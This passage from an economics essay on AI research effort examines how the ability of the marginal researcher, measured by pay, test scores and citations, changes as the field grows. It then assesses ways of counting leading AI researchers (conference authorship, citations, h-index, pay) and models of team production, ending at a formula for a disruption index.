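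At any moment, *b* equals the ability of the marginal recruit divided by the average ability of researchers already in the field. If a field of 100 people hires one more, headcount rises by 1%, but weighted effort rises by 1% only if the newcomer is as able as the average. When research employs the most able 1% of workers and $\sigma$ is 1, the marginal recruit is 10.2 times as able as the median worker and the average researcher is 15.2 times as able. *b* has then fallen to 0.67.

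The formula uses the field's share of the workforce, not its headcount. If the workforce and the field both double, the field still takes the top 1%, so its average ability stays the same and *b* is 1. Duplicated work, which λ measures, can get worse whenever the number of researchers rises, even if the field's share stays the same.

Real recruitment follows ability only loosely. Suppose the correlation between log ability and whatever determines who becomes a researcher is 0.5. A workforce with a $\sigma$ of 1 then gives a *b* of 0.85, the same as strict selection with a $\sigma$ of 0.5. Strict selection would also make researchers more similar in ability than working scientists seem to be. Within the top 1% of a workforce with a $\sigma$ of 1, the 90–10 ratio is only about 2, while the range that seemed defensible for working scientists was 3 to 11. So either the workforce varies more than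 this or recruitment is fairly noisy, and these two explanations change *b* in opposite directions.

### Estimating ability from pay

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026), forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, estimates how far the average ability of American researchers has fallen.

In their model, people first decide whether to go to college, which pays off more for those with greater general ability. Graduates then choose between research and other skilled work, depending on their ability in each, the pay, and how much they like the work. A worker's earnings are the going price for a unit of ability multiplied by the number of units the worker has.

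Ekerdt and Wu combined census data with a survey of graduates that covers their main activity at work. They counted graduates in science and engineering occupations, or related ones, as researchers if their main activity was research or development. When the demographic groups in their data are combined, researchers rose from about 0.8% of American workers in 1960 to 2.2% in 2021, while graduates rose from about 10% to 39%.

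Since the data contain no direct measure of research ability, the estimate relies on two patterns in pay:

- If a group expands by taking in less able people, earnings within it should spread out. In slides on the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2025) reported that the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates between 1960 and 2017.
- People who switch between research and other work are probably close to the margin between them. After adjustment for gender, race and ethnicity, researchers who left research had earned 5.2% less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned 13.4% more than those who stayed in other work.

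The second pattern suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one, as the selection effect requires.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Their earlier draft (2024) put the fall at 49% up to 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The slides imply that general ability has a $\sigma$ of about 1.16. With that $\sigma$, the formula above gives a 51% fall in graduates' average ability if college takes the ablest 10.4% of workers in 1960 and the ablest 36.9% in 2017, as it does in the model. The share of graduates who became researchers went down, so selection between research and other graduate work slightly offset the fall.

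This makes it harder to apply the estimate to a single field. In the model, general ability does not affect whether a graduate chooses research. Researchers therefore have the same average general ability as graduates overall, and that average would have fallen just as much if the number of researchers had never changed. The 52.6% mostly measures how mass higher education changed the pool of graduates. Dividing it by the growth in the number of researchers would not give *b* for a field that expands by attracting more of the existing graduates.

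The slides include enough data to estimate the effect of this second kind of expansion. Ability in research and ability in other graduate work are correlated at 0.96, so people who choose research are only slightly better at it than those who don't. With these figures, a rise in research's share of graduates from 0.1% to 1% would reduce average ability by about 15%, and *b* would be 0.93.

Pay can also become more unequal for reasons unrelated to who went to college, such as employers paying more for the same difference in skill. That would make the estimated fall in graduates' ability too large. If half the rise in earnings dispersion had some other cause, the same rough calculation would give a fall of about 41% instead of 51%. Ekerdt and Wu also considered whether the ageing of researchers could explain the wider spread, but found similar trends among researchers aged 35 or under.

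### How much of the productivity decline it explains

According to the 2024 draft, the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) stayed roughly constant. Each researcher therefore seemed to contribute about a sixth as much to growth in 2017 as in 1960. If average ability halved over that period, total research ability rose threefold, and the contribution per unit of ability fell to a third of its 1960 level.

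Ekerdt and Wu write in their newer abstract that the adjusted decline is half the one in the literature. On a log scale, halving a sixfold decline explains about 39% of it. The rest needs another explanation, such as ideas getting harder to find.

In an example on the slides, the correction nearly doubles the predicted long-run growth rate, from 0.58% to 1.08% a year. It raises the exponent $\phi$ from −0.72 to 0.07, which means that earlier progress slightly helps later research instead of hindering it. Dilution stops once research's share of the workforce stops rising, whereas a negative $\phi$ would lower growth permanently.

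Some economists doubt that research productivity has fallen. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes a study by Fort and colleagues that used more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research spending as they used to. Average ability could still have fallen, because if less able researchers are paid proportionately less, a dollar buys as much ability as before, spread over more people.

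### What dividing by a wage corrects

Whether dividing research spending by graduates' pay, as Bloom and colleagues did, corrects for quality depends on whose ability has changed.

Imagine that every unit of ability costs $50,000 a year. In the first year, 100 researchers have two units each and earn $100,000, so total spending is $10 million. Decades later, 200 researchers have one unit each and earn $50,000, and spending is still $10 million. Research effort is 200 units in both years. The result of dividing by the average graduate's pay depends on what has happened to other graduates:

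| | Average graduate's pay in the later year | "Effective researchers", first year | "Effective researchers", later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only researchers became less able | $100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| All graduates became less able | $50,000 | 100 | 200 |

The method gives the right answer in the first row. In the second row, it counts researchers without adjusting for their ability, because the wage in the denominator has fallen along with that ability. Ekerdt and Wu attribute nearly all of the decline in ability to the second case. Their count of researchers has grown about as fast since 1960 as Bloom and colleagues' effective number, as we would expect if the wage adjustment had removed little of the change in ability.

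The 4.3% a year that Davidson used for a typical research effort is therefore closer to a headcount growth rate than its description suggests, which makes it more comparable with the 11.4% he used for AI. But if AI's recruits had become weaker relative to other graduates, the decline would show up in AI research spending divided by graduate pay, provided that employers paid AI researchers according to their ability.

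### Test scores, patents and doctoral students

Evidence that does not depend on pay also suggests a decline. Ekerdt and Wu compared Armed Forces Qualification Test scores from two cohorts of young Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Among those who became scientists or engineers, the later cohort had lower and more widely spread scores. Other workers' scores showed no such change, so a general fall in test performance can't explain the difference. However, the test measures school-level reading and mathematics, and someone can do well on it without being good at research.

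They also counted how often later patents cited each inventor's work, comparing inventors in the same year and only during the first ten years after each inventor's first patent. Inventors who started in the 1990s received about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The deficit was 30% for those who started in the 2000s and 43% for those who started in the 2010s. It hardly changed when they adjusted for the field of technology and the number of co-inventors.

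Ekerdt and Wu stress that this is only suggestive. In any given year, the later cohort has less experience, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of starting date, calendar year and experience, because any two of them determine the third. If inventors now have more to learn before they can do good work, later cohorts would do worse at first without being any less able.

The closest thing to an experiment is Denmark's expansion of its doctoral programmes after a policy change in 2002. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, cited in Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 draft, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially. The drop seems to have come from expanding research training rather than college education.

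### What pushes average ability up

A field can grow without going further down the ability distribution by recruiting people it previously excluded. If it used to take the most able 1% of men and no women, it could double by adding the most able 1% of women, and *b* would be exactly 1. Based on the figures in Ekerdt and Wu's appendix, white men were about 86% of American researchers in 1960 and 42% in 2021. Wider access to education therefore lowers average ability when colleges admit weaker students, but raises it when they admit strong students whom poverty or discrimination had kept out.

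Migration has a similar effect. The foreign-born share of American researchers rose from about 13% in 1970 to 31% in 2021. As an extreme case, Ekerdt and Wu attributed all differences in pay and career choice between immigrants and natives to ability. Under that assumption, average ability fell by 31.7% after 1970 instead of 37.6%, so immigration offset less than a sixth of the fall. The true offset is probably smaller, because the assumption would put the average immigrant's research ability at the 95th percentile of American-born workers, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible. In a forecast for the whole world, a migrant adds to research effort only if they would have done less or worse research at home.

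Pay and prestige can draw talent from other fields, and a modest improvement in recruitment can keep average ability from falling. In the workforce with a $\sigma$ of 1, if a field grows from 0.1% to 1% of workers and the correlation between log ability and recruitment stays at 0.5, average ability falls by 29%. If the correlation rises to 0.66 as the field grows, average ability does not fall, and if it rises to 0.8, average ability increases by about a third and *b* is 1.12.

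Better training can help people of a given ability achieve more. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* uses data on applicants to the economics doctoral programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to estimate how much eight elite programmes add to their graduates' research. Much of the gap between graduates of elite and other programmes disappears after controlling for how MIT's admissions committee ranked them as applicants, but large differences remain.

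The study supports both the selection effect and the value of training. The committee's rankings predicted long-run research success very well, so at least one kind of recruiter can identify able people in advance. If the best programmes grow more slowly than their field, a smaller share of newcomers gets the best training.

### Newcomers who will later leave

A fast-growing field also has an unusually large share of beginners, many of whom will not stay. In *Publish or Perish* (2023), Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades and found that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over a career. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists publish for longer, so the older scientists who remain are a select group. Young researchers are at their most creative, but less able on average because the weaker ones have not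 yet left.

This selective attrition can lower average ability in a growing field. Suppose that half of each year's recruits leave after five years and the other half stay for thirty. People who will leave early make up 14% of the field if recruitment is constant, and 30% if it grows by 11.4% a year. If they are half as able as those who stay, average ability is about 9% lower in the growing field.

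Selective attrition lowers the growth of quality-weighted effort only while the field's growth rate is rising. If the field grows at a steady 11.4% a year, the share of researchers who will later leave stays at 30%, so quality-weighted effort grows as fast as headcount.

Biomedicine may not be a good guide to AI here. Someone who stops publishing may have moved to a company that keeps its research secret, and early bad luck can drive able people out. Young researchers' greater creativity also offsets some of the loss, and might outweigh it in a field whose methods change quickly.

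### Which force has prevailed in AI?

The American estimates give a starting point for AI if it recruited from the same pool as other research. A 52.6% fall over 61 years is about 1.2% a year. If AI shared in this general decline, and the *b* of 0.93 applied to its own expansion among graduates, weighted effort would grow by about 9.2% a year when headcount grew by 11.4%, making the overall *b* about 0.8. The general decline accounts for more than half of the gap between the two growth rates, so the 4.3% for a typical research effort would need a similar deduction.

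This *b* may be too low. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and in the worked case dilution is weaker when the share is smaller. With a $\sigma$ of 1, *b* is 0.75 for growth from 0.01% to 0.1% of workers and 0.70 for growth from 0.1% to 1%. AI's pay and prestige have also risen as the field has grown, which would tend to attract abler people from physics, mathematics and other parts of computer science. For a forecast of AGI, AI's gain from these moves counts in full, even if science as a whole gains nothing.

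But the 0.93 could also be too high for AI. It describes people choosing between all research and all other graduate work, who are almost equally able at both. Talent for AI research may be more specialised, and the small groups who worked on AI in its early decades may have been exceptional.

These studies don't provide direct evidence on AI. Ekerdt and Wu pool all the sciences and engineering, while Yu and colleagues cover biomedicine. Settling the question would require comparing successive cohorts entering AI on a measure taken before they entered, such as test scores, olympiad results or admissions rankings, and doing the same for the fields that compete with AI for talent. Without that comparison, a *b* between 0.7 and 1 seems reasonable for the whole period since 1956, though it could be above 1 for the years when AI became much more attractive.

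## How can leading AI researchers be counted?

The pay and test-score evidence on *b* comes from other fields, but several organisations count AI researchers who could be considered elite. If AI had grown by taking on weaker people, the number of leading researchers should have risen more slowly than the total. But some definitions of "elite" determine the result of this comparison regardless of the data.

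### Relative and absolute thresholds

A relative threshold defines the elite as a fixed share of the field. The top 2% of 10,000 researchers is 200 people, and the top 2% of 100,000 is 2,000. This elite grows exactly as fast as the field regardless of the recruits' quality, so it would always suggest a *b* of 1. An elite defined by a fixed number of yearly prizes can't grow at all, even if the field does.

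An absolute threshold, such as a fixed level of ability, can reveal a change in talent. Suppose a field grows from 10,000 researchers to 100,000, and ability is lognormal with $\sigma = 1$. In the last column of the table, the 90,000 newcomers are half as able as the original researchers.

| Measure | 10,000 researchers | 100,000, newcomers equally able | 100,000, newcomers half as able |
|---|---|---|---|
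| Top 2% | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Winners of ten yearly prizes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers above a fixed level of ability | 200 | 2,000 | 470 |
| Quality-weighted effort | 10,000 | 100,000 | 55,000 |

Only counting the researchers above a fixed level of ability distinguishes the two cases, and it exaggerates the difference. In the last column, weighted effort grows 5.5-fold, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.74, but the number of leading researchers grows only 2.4-fold, which would correspond to 0.37. Halving the newcomers' ability halves their contribution, but it cuts the share of them above that level from 2% to 0.3%. Estimating *b* from the growth in leading researchers would therefore make the selection effect look too strong, even if the count were perfect.

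Nobody can observe ability directly, so counts of leading researchers use accepted papers, citations or authorship. The ability needed to reach a given number of these can change from year to year.

### Authors at top conferences

NeurIPS is perhaps the most prestigious AI conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, treats authors of accepted NeurIPS papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and authors of the few papers chosen for oral presentation as roughly the top 2%. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo looked up the education and employers of 867 authors of 186 randomly chosen papers from the 2022 conference, and of all 955 authors of the 190 oral papers.

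These percentages correspond to the conference's acceptance rates, so they describe papers rather than people. A researcher who submits five papers, each with a 20% chance of acceptance, has a 67% chance of joining the "top 20%". Researchers who submitted nothing aren't included in the calculation.

The 2019 and 2022 figures below come from MacroPolo. The 2025 figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), except the number of orals, which comes from a post by a forum user called root (2025).

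| NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 6,614 | 10,411 | 21,575 |
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Acceptance rate | 21.6% | 25.7% | 24.5% |
| Orals | About 33 | 190 | 77 |
| Orals as a share of submissions | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Acceptance at NeurIPS has behaved much like a relative threshold, even though a paper has to meet an absolute standard. Submissions rose 3.3-fold in six years and acceptances 3.7-fold. The computer vision conference CVPR shows a similar pattern. According to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026), submissions more than doubled in five years, to 16,092, while the acceptance rate stayed in the low to mid 20s percent.

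If a venue's acceptance rate holds steady, either its standard and the average quality of submissions both stayed the same, or both fell. Limited space could force the standard up as submissions grow, but the NeurIPS chairs wrote that in 2025 they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. They thought their decisions were consistent with the standards of earlier years. They also wrote that growth had made reviewing noisier, because they had to recruit less experienced reviewers and area chairs, and because new topics fell outside reviewers' expertise. If reviewing is noisier, an accepted paper is now weaker evidence of its authors' ability than it used to be.

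If leading AI researchers are identified by who wrote the orals, the count can depend heavily on the organisers. By this measure, their number grew almost sixfold between 2019 and 2022, then fell by about 60% while submissions doubled. A change in the number of slots is a much more likely explanation for the fall than a collapse in talent.

Longer author lists also loosen the threshold. MacroPolo's samples had 3.9 authors per paper in 2019 and 4.7 in 2022. At those averages, all accepted papers together had about 5,500 author places in 2019 and 12,400 in 2022, a 2.3-fold rise, while submissions rose only 1.6-fold. There were fewer individuals than places because some people appeared on several papers, but adding authors to a paper still puts more people in the "top 20%" without making the paper any better.

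The trackers are better suited to showing where leading researchers come from and where they work, which is what their makers wanted to know. MacroPolo found that the share of top-tier authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. But the answer can depend on the threshold for counting as leading. According to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese financial news site, Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed the authors' institutions for all 5,356 papers at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. Institutions in mainland China had 43.7% of the papers and American ones 31.9%, but among papers chosen for oral presentation, American institutions had about 40% and Chinese ones about 30%.

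Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, avoided moving thresholds by following named individuals. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 with Chinese first degrees who were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. A fixed list like this shows where people go, but it can't show whether the elite has grown, because no new researchers are added to it.

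It also shows how much the members of an elite can differ when one accepted paper is enough to enter it. One of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. His company has released some of the best open models, but the tracker counts him the same as any other author in the sample.

### Citations and the h-index

Instead of counting conference authors, one could count researchers with more than, say, 1,000 citations. MacroPolo decided against citations because survey papers collect them easily, groups of authors can agree to cite each other, and cultural biases affect whose work gets noticed. For measuring growth, citation inflation is a bigger problem.

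Papers can collect more citations without being any better, because their field has grown or reference lists have lengthened. If 1,000 papers a year each cite 20 earlier papers from their field, they produce 20,000 citations. If the field grows to 2,000 papers a year, each citing 30, they produce 60,000. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found a clear trend towards more references per paper in 17 million papers published since 2000.

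Even modest citation inflation can greatly increase the number of researchers who meet a fixed citation threshold. If 2% of the 10,000 researchers in the first table met the threshold, doubling everyone's citations would raise that share to about 9%. The number counted as leading researchers would more than quadruple, even though nobody had become more able.

Researchers' citation counts can rise past a threshold quickly. Johnston and Zegart report in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that the median citation count of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open models, rose from 249 to 681 between two counts. Among a key team of 31, the median rose from roughly 700 to 1,200, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's 2025 work. A threshold of 1,000 citations would have excluded the typical member of this team from the elite at the first count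 but included them at the second.

A researcher's *h*-index is less sensitive to inflation. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (May 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues calculated the index for conferences rather than people. They collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and divided them into five subfields. Computer vision ranked highest in academic impact, but it also had the most papers (28,934). A larger collection has more chances to contain highly cited papers, so a high *h*-index there need not mean that its researchers are better.

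The team also fitted a power law to citations. If the paper with rank $x$ has $y$ citations,

$$y=Cx^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the number of citations of the top paper and $\alpha$ measures how concentrated citations are. The *h*-index is the rank at which rank and citations are equal, so setting $x$ and $y$ to $h$ gives

$$h=C^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 1 and 10,000 citations for the top paper, $h$ is 100. If every paper's citations double, $h$ rises to 141, an increase of 41%. The *h*-index of a researcher whose papers follow the same curve would also rise by 41%, so any fixed *h*-index threshold gets easier to reach as citations inflate.

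Recent cohorts have the opposite problem. In the same data, citations peaked for papers from around 2020, and the team suggests that later papers may not have had time to accumulate citations. A citation threshold therefore undercounts the newest researchers, which could easily be mistaken for a fall in their ability. Comparing cohorts at the same career stage would remove this bias but not the inflation.

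### Credit for a ten-author paper

Counting papers or citations per person requires a rule for dividing credit among co-authors. Full credit counts a paper once for every author, while fractional credit gives each of $n$ authors $1/n$ of a paper. Other rules credit only the first author, who in AI has usually done most of the work, or only the last, who is usually the head of the laboratory.

| Rule | First author | Each of the eight middle authors | Last author | Total |
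|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fractional credit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last author only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year alone, then start putting all ten names on every paper. Under full credit, each has ten papers a year, so all ten researchers would pass a threshold of five. Under fractional credit, each still has one. The amount of research hasn't changed, so fractional credit is better for measuring growth.

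Cunningham and colleagues found that output per author has fallen since 2000 when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. They suggest that large collaborations take more effort to run, or that more papers list "gift" authors who contributed little. Gift authorship raises the *h*-index of those who receive it without lowering anyone else's, so an *h*-index threshold rewards it.

Fractional credit splits a paper equally among its authors, so the one who had the idea gets no more than one who ran a single test. Counting only people who are repeatedly first authors avoids this problem and filters out those who were lucky once. But successful researchers tend to stop being first authors when they start to supervise others, so this count misses many of the most influential ones. Counting repeated last authors includes these supervisors, but their number depends on how many laboratories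 have funding. Neither method works for papers that list authors alphabetically, as some theoretical papers do.

### The growth in computer science authors

The most detailed recent figures come from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. They studied 852,481 computer science papers that researchers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2010 and 2025, along with formal publications in the DBLP database and submissions to ICLR. Under fractional credit, each paper supplies exactly one unit of credit, so the number of papers $P$ is the number of authors $A$ multiplied by the average output per author $Q$:

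$$P=A\,Q$$

On a logarithmic scale, growth in papers is the sum of growth in authors and growth in average output, meaning papers divided by authors. From 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv grew about 12-fold and the number of authors about 14-fold. Average output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50 because the average paper had 80% more authors, while the average author's name appeared on only 53% more papers.

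If papers were a fair measure of contribution, these figures would imply a *b* of 0.94 for computer science, and the corresponding figures for AI would imply 0.97. But the growth in authors overstates the growth in researchers, because computer scientists became more likely to use arXiv. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of papers on arXiv grew 12-fold, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled.

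The number of authors roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about 156,000 to 309,000, and average output fell by just 1%. This stability hides a large turnover:

| Group | Authors | Average output, 2021 | Average output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returning after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |

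New authors produced only a third as much as those active in both 2021 and 2025. Authors who were active in 2021 but not in 2025 had produced just as little, so the low output of new authors is not necessarily a sign of weaker recruits. Many newcomers are also not beginners, since about three-quarters of those who first appeared on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

A selection effect could still exist. Li and colleagues note that AI tools save researchers time in writing, so the average might have stayed constant because better tools made up for less able authors. Papers could also have become less valuable on average, which a count of papers would not show.

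Output became more unequal over the same four years. The Gini coefficient for fractional output rose by 11.3% and the variance by 60.8%, the largest four-year increases since 2010. When authors who published in both years were grouped by past output, the Gini coefficient rose in every group. For instance, among those previously in the top 5% for first-author papers, average output rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year.

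So the inequality grew largely among people who were already in the field, which a fall in the quality of recruits can't explain. Some of the growth may come from dividing credit for each paper among its authors. More authors are now credited with less than a quarter of a paper a year, and 90% of these had a single paper with at least five authors. The rise in the Gini coefficient is therefore poor evidence for a *b* below 1.

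### Company researchers who publish little

Every measure so far misses researchers who don't publish. The omission grows as leading researchers move to companies that keep their best work secret. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who stayed at American institutions, 41 now work for companies, and many in the group have moved from universities to companies since 2019.

Movement of this kind can make a growing elite appear to stagnate. If a tenth of leading researchers published nothing in one year and 40% published nothing a few years later, an elite that had doubled would seem to have grown by only a third. DeepSeek's researchers at least had papers that others could cite. If the company had kept its methods secret, its key team would have looked much less distinguished for the same work.

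### What pay offers reveal

Counting leading researchers by their pay can include those who publish nothing. Pay also reflects what an employer expects from a researcher in future, which is closer to the weight in the formula than past citations are.

Pay gaps between researchers at AI companies far exceed the twofold gap that Shockley found. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. The New York Times reported that summer that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. That is about $62.5 million a year, enough to hire more than sixty researchers at $1 million each, so Meta apparently thought that this researcher could do something that sixty others could not.

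That doesn't give the person a weight of sixty, because pay can differ much more than contribution. A researcher's value to a company depends on how much computing power their ideas apply to. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and many available researchers could each make it 1% more efficient, which is worth $100 million. Competition among them keeps their pay at $1 million. One exceptional researcher could make it 1.2% more efficient, which is worth another $20 million, so rival companies of the same size might bid their pay up to $21 million. The exceptional researcher would then earn 21 times as much as the others for contributing 1.2 times as much.

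If the company spent $10 million on computing instead, the same advantage would be worth $20,000. Pay at the top can therefore rise a thousandfold because budgets have grown, even if nobody's ability changes. Pay also reflects things that are worth nothing to the field as a whole, such as taking a key person away from a competitor. The highest bidder for a researcher is often the one who has overestimated them most.

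These offers would badly distort a wage-based measure of effort, such as the one Bloom and colleagues use. If the average graduate earned $100,000, one salary of $62.5 million would count as 625 effective researchers.

### Has the elite grown more slowly than the field?

In the data from *Behind the Paper Explosion*, 2,512 authors had more than four papers each in 2025 under fractional credit, making up 0.8% of all authors and 11.4% of the papers. Authors above the same threshold had about 7.1% of the papers in 2021, calculated from the figures Li, Niu and colleagues give. Between those years, the group's combined output grew 3.2-fold while the total number of authors doubled. The group's size also grew faster than the field, unless its members in 2021 averaged fewer than 4.4 papers each, barely above the threshold.

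This elite appears to have pulled ahead of the field. About nine in ten of its members were already active in 2021, but most of those had four papers or fewer that year. So many established researchers are unlikely to have become much more able in four years. They may have had more students, more senior posts or better software, any of which would make four papers a year easier to reach.

NeurIPS orals are the only series here in which the elite grew more slowly than the field. The number of orals rose 2.3-fold between 2019 and 2025 while submissions rose 3.3-fold, but it jumped to 190 in between, which shows that these changes have little to do with talent. None of these series provides reliable evidence that the number of leading AI researchers has grown more slowly than the field, or that it has kept pace. Anyone who wants to use a *b* below 1 for AI still has to rely on studies of other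 fields, such as Ekerdt and Wu's estimates from pay.

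## Does individual ability still matter when large teams build AI models?

Quality-weighted effort is the sum of researchers' individual contributions, treated as if each were separate from the others. This is a fair way to describe a field where people work alone or in small groups, but it fits less well when hundreds or thousands of people work on one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day.

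### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or to how it learns from feedback, which researchers test in small experiments. Meanwhile, other staff collect and clean data, engineers write the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and the company obtains the chips, buildings and electricity. The company then commits much of its computing power to one long training run.

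*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, sketches a typical month at an AI company. Most of the computing power goes into the main training run, and the research teams share the rest. Each team makes about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at one scale are tested at a larger one, and the best end up in the main run. The forecast divides this work into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it and watching for problems).

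The companies' author lists show how large the groups have become. Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000.

These lists are a poor record of researcher-years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists people as core contributors if they worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and as contributors if they worked on it for at least a fifth. Two people can therefore both be listed as contributors although one worked on the model three times as long as the other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists data annotators and business staff as well as researchers and engineers. Google's list could therefore be a hundred times as long as GPT-3's without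 a hundredfold rise in research effort.

### Adding, taking the best, or failing with the weakest

How much one able person adds to a team depends on how the members' work is combined. Suppose a star has an ability of 10 and an ordinary colleague has an ability of 1.

Suppose one researcher contributes 10 units of work and a colleague contributes 1. If they write separate tests for a model, their contributions add up to 11. If both design the same component and the company adopts the better design, the result is 10, and the colleague's work adds nothing. But if one prepares the data and the other writes the training code, a serious mistake by either can ruin the training run, so the pair may do little better than its weaker member.

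The economist Michael Kremer modeled this last case in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a team's chance of success is the product of each worker's chance of doing their task properly. If one worker succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, the pair succeeds 45% of the time, which is less often than the weaker worker alone. Raising the weaker worker's success rate by ten percentage points raises the pair's by nine, while the same improvement in the stronger worker raises it by only five.

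Small differences in individual reliability can have a large effect when a team's success depends on every member. If a training run needs 100 people to get their part right and each independently does so 99% of the time, the run succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, companies reduce this dependence by testing parts separately and saving copies of the model during training, so that engineers can go back to an earlier copy when something breaks.

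One formula covers most of these cases. For $n$ people with abilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the power mean is

$$M_\rho=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho=1$ this is the ordinary average, so multiplying it by $n$ gives the sum of the members' abilities. It approaches the ability of the best member as $\rho$ rises, and that of the weakest as $\rho$ falls far below zero. With $\rho=-1$ it is the harmonic average, which gives more weight to weaker members. For abilities of 10 and 1, the harmonic average is 1.8 and the ordinary average is 5.5.

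The rule also determines who should work with whom. The table shows the combined output of two stars and two ordinary researchers, who can form two mixed pairs or work with their equals:

| Rule for each pair | Two mixed pairs | Stars together, others together |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 22 | 22 |
| Best member | 20 | 11 |
| Harmonic average | 3.6 | 11 |
| Weakest member | 2 | 11 |

A researcher's weight is independent of their colleagues only under the adding rule. Under the other rules, a researcher with a weight of ten in one team may have a different weight in another.

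### What papers and patents suggest

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents to estimate which rule best predicts a team's impact from its members' citation records. They gave each person an index of citation impact that took account of their co-authors, then compared the members' indices with the citations of their joint work. Teams generally did better than people working alone. According to the abstract, members with fewer citations predicted the team's impact better than those with more, and the best prediction was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' indices. Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019) quotes the abstract and connects it with the O-ring model.

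People also tended to team up with others of similar citation impact, in every field of science and patenting. Kremer's model predicts this, since employers get more from able workers by putting them together. But researchers of similar standing also tend to work in the same departments and go to the same conferences, so they might pair up even if a team's output were just the sum of its members' abilities.

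The harmonic average predicts a team's impact, but it may not describe what would happen if the team replaced its weakest member. Suppose a famous professor puts the best ideas into papers with other professors and gives the routine projects to first-year students. The papers with students will get fewer citations even if the students do everything perfectly. Ahmadpoor and Jones's index predicted the success of later papers and patents better than existing measures, so it measures something about individuals, but it is less certain that the weaker partner causes the lower impact.

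Applying the result to AI companies is also risky, because most papers have only a handful of authors. If the harmonic rule held for a team of 100, replacing one ordinary member with a star with an ability of 10 would raise the average by less than 1%. Replacing one of 100 stars with an ordinary researcher would lower it by only 8%, compared with 82% in a team of two stars. So even under this rule, most individuals in a very large group are nearly dispensable, although a whole staff of able people is valuable.

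### Large teams and small ones

Teamwork was already the norm in science long before AI companies grew large. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Teams also wrote a growing share of the most-cited work. *The Science of Collaboration* reports that 90% of science and engineering publications have more than one author.

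Teamwork does not necessarily make people more productive, even if team papers are cited more. A four-author paper uses up to four people's time, and its authors have more colleagues who may cite it. But many problems now need more skills than one person has, and building a frontier model seems to be one of them.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) asked whether large teams do the same kind of work as small ones. They used a disruption index, which depends on whether later authors cite a paper instead of its references or along with them:

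$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

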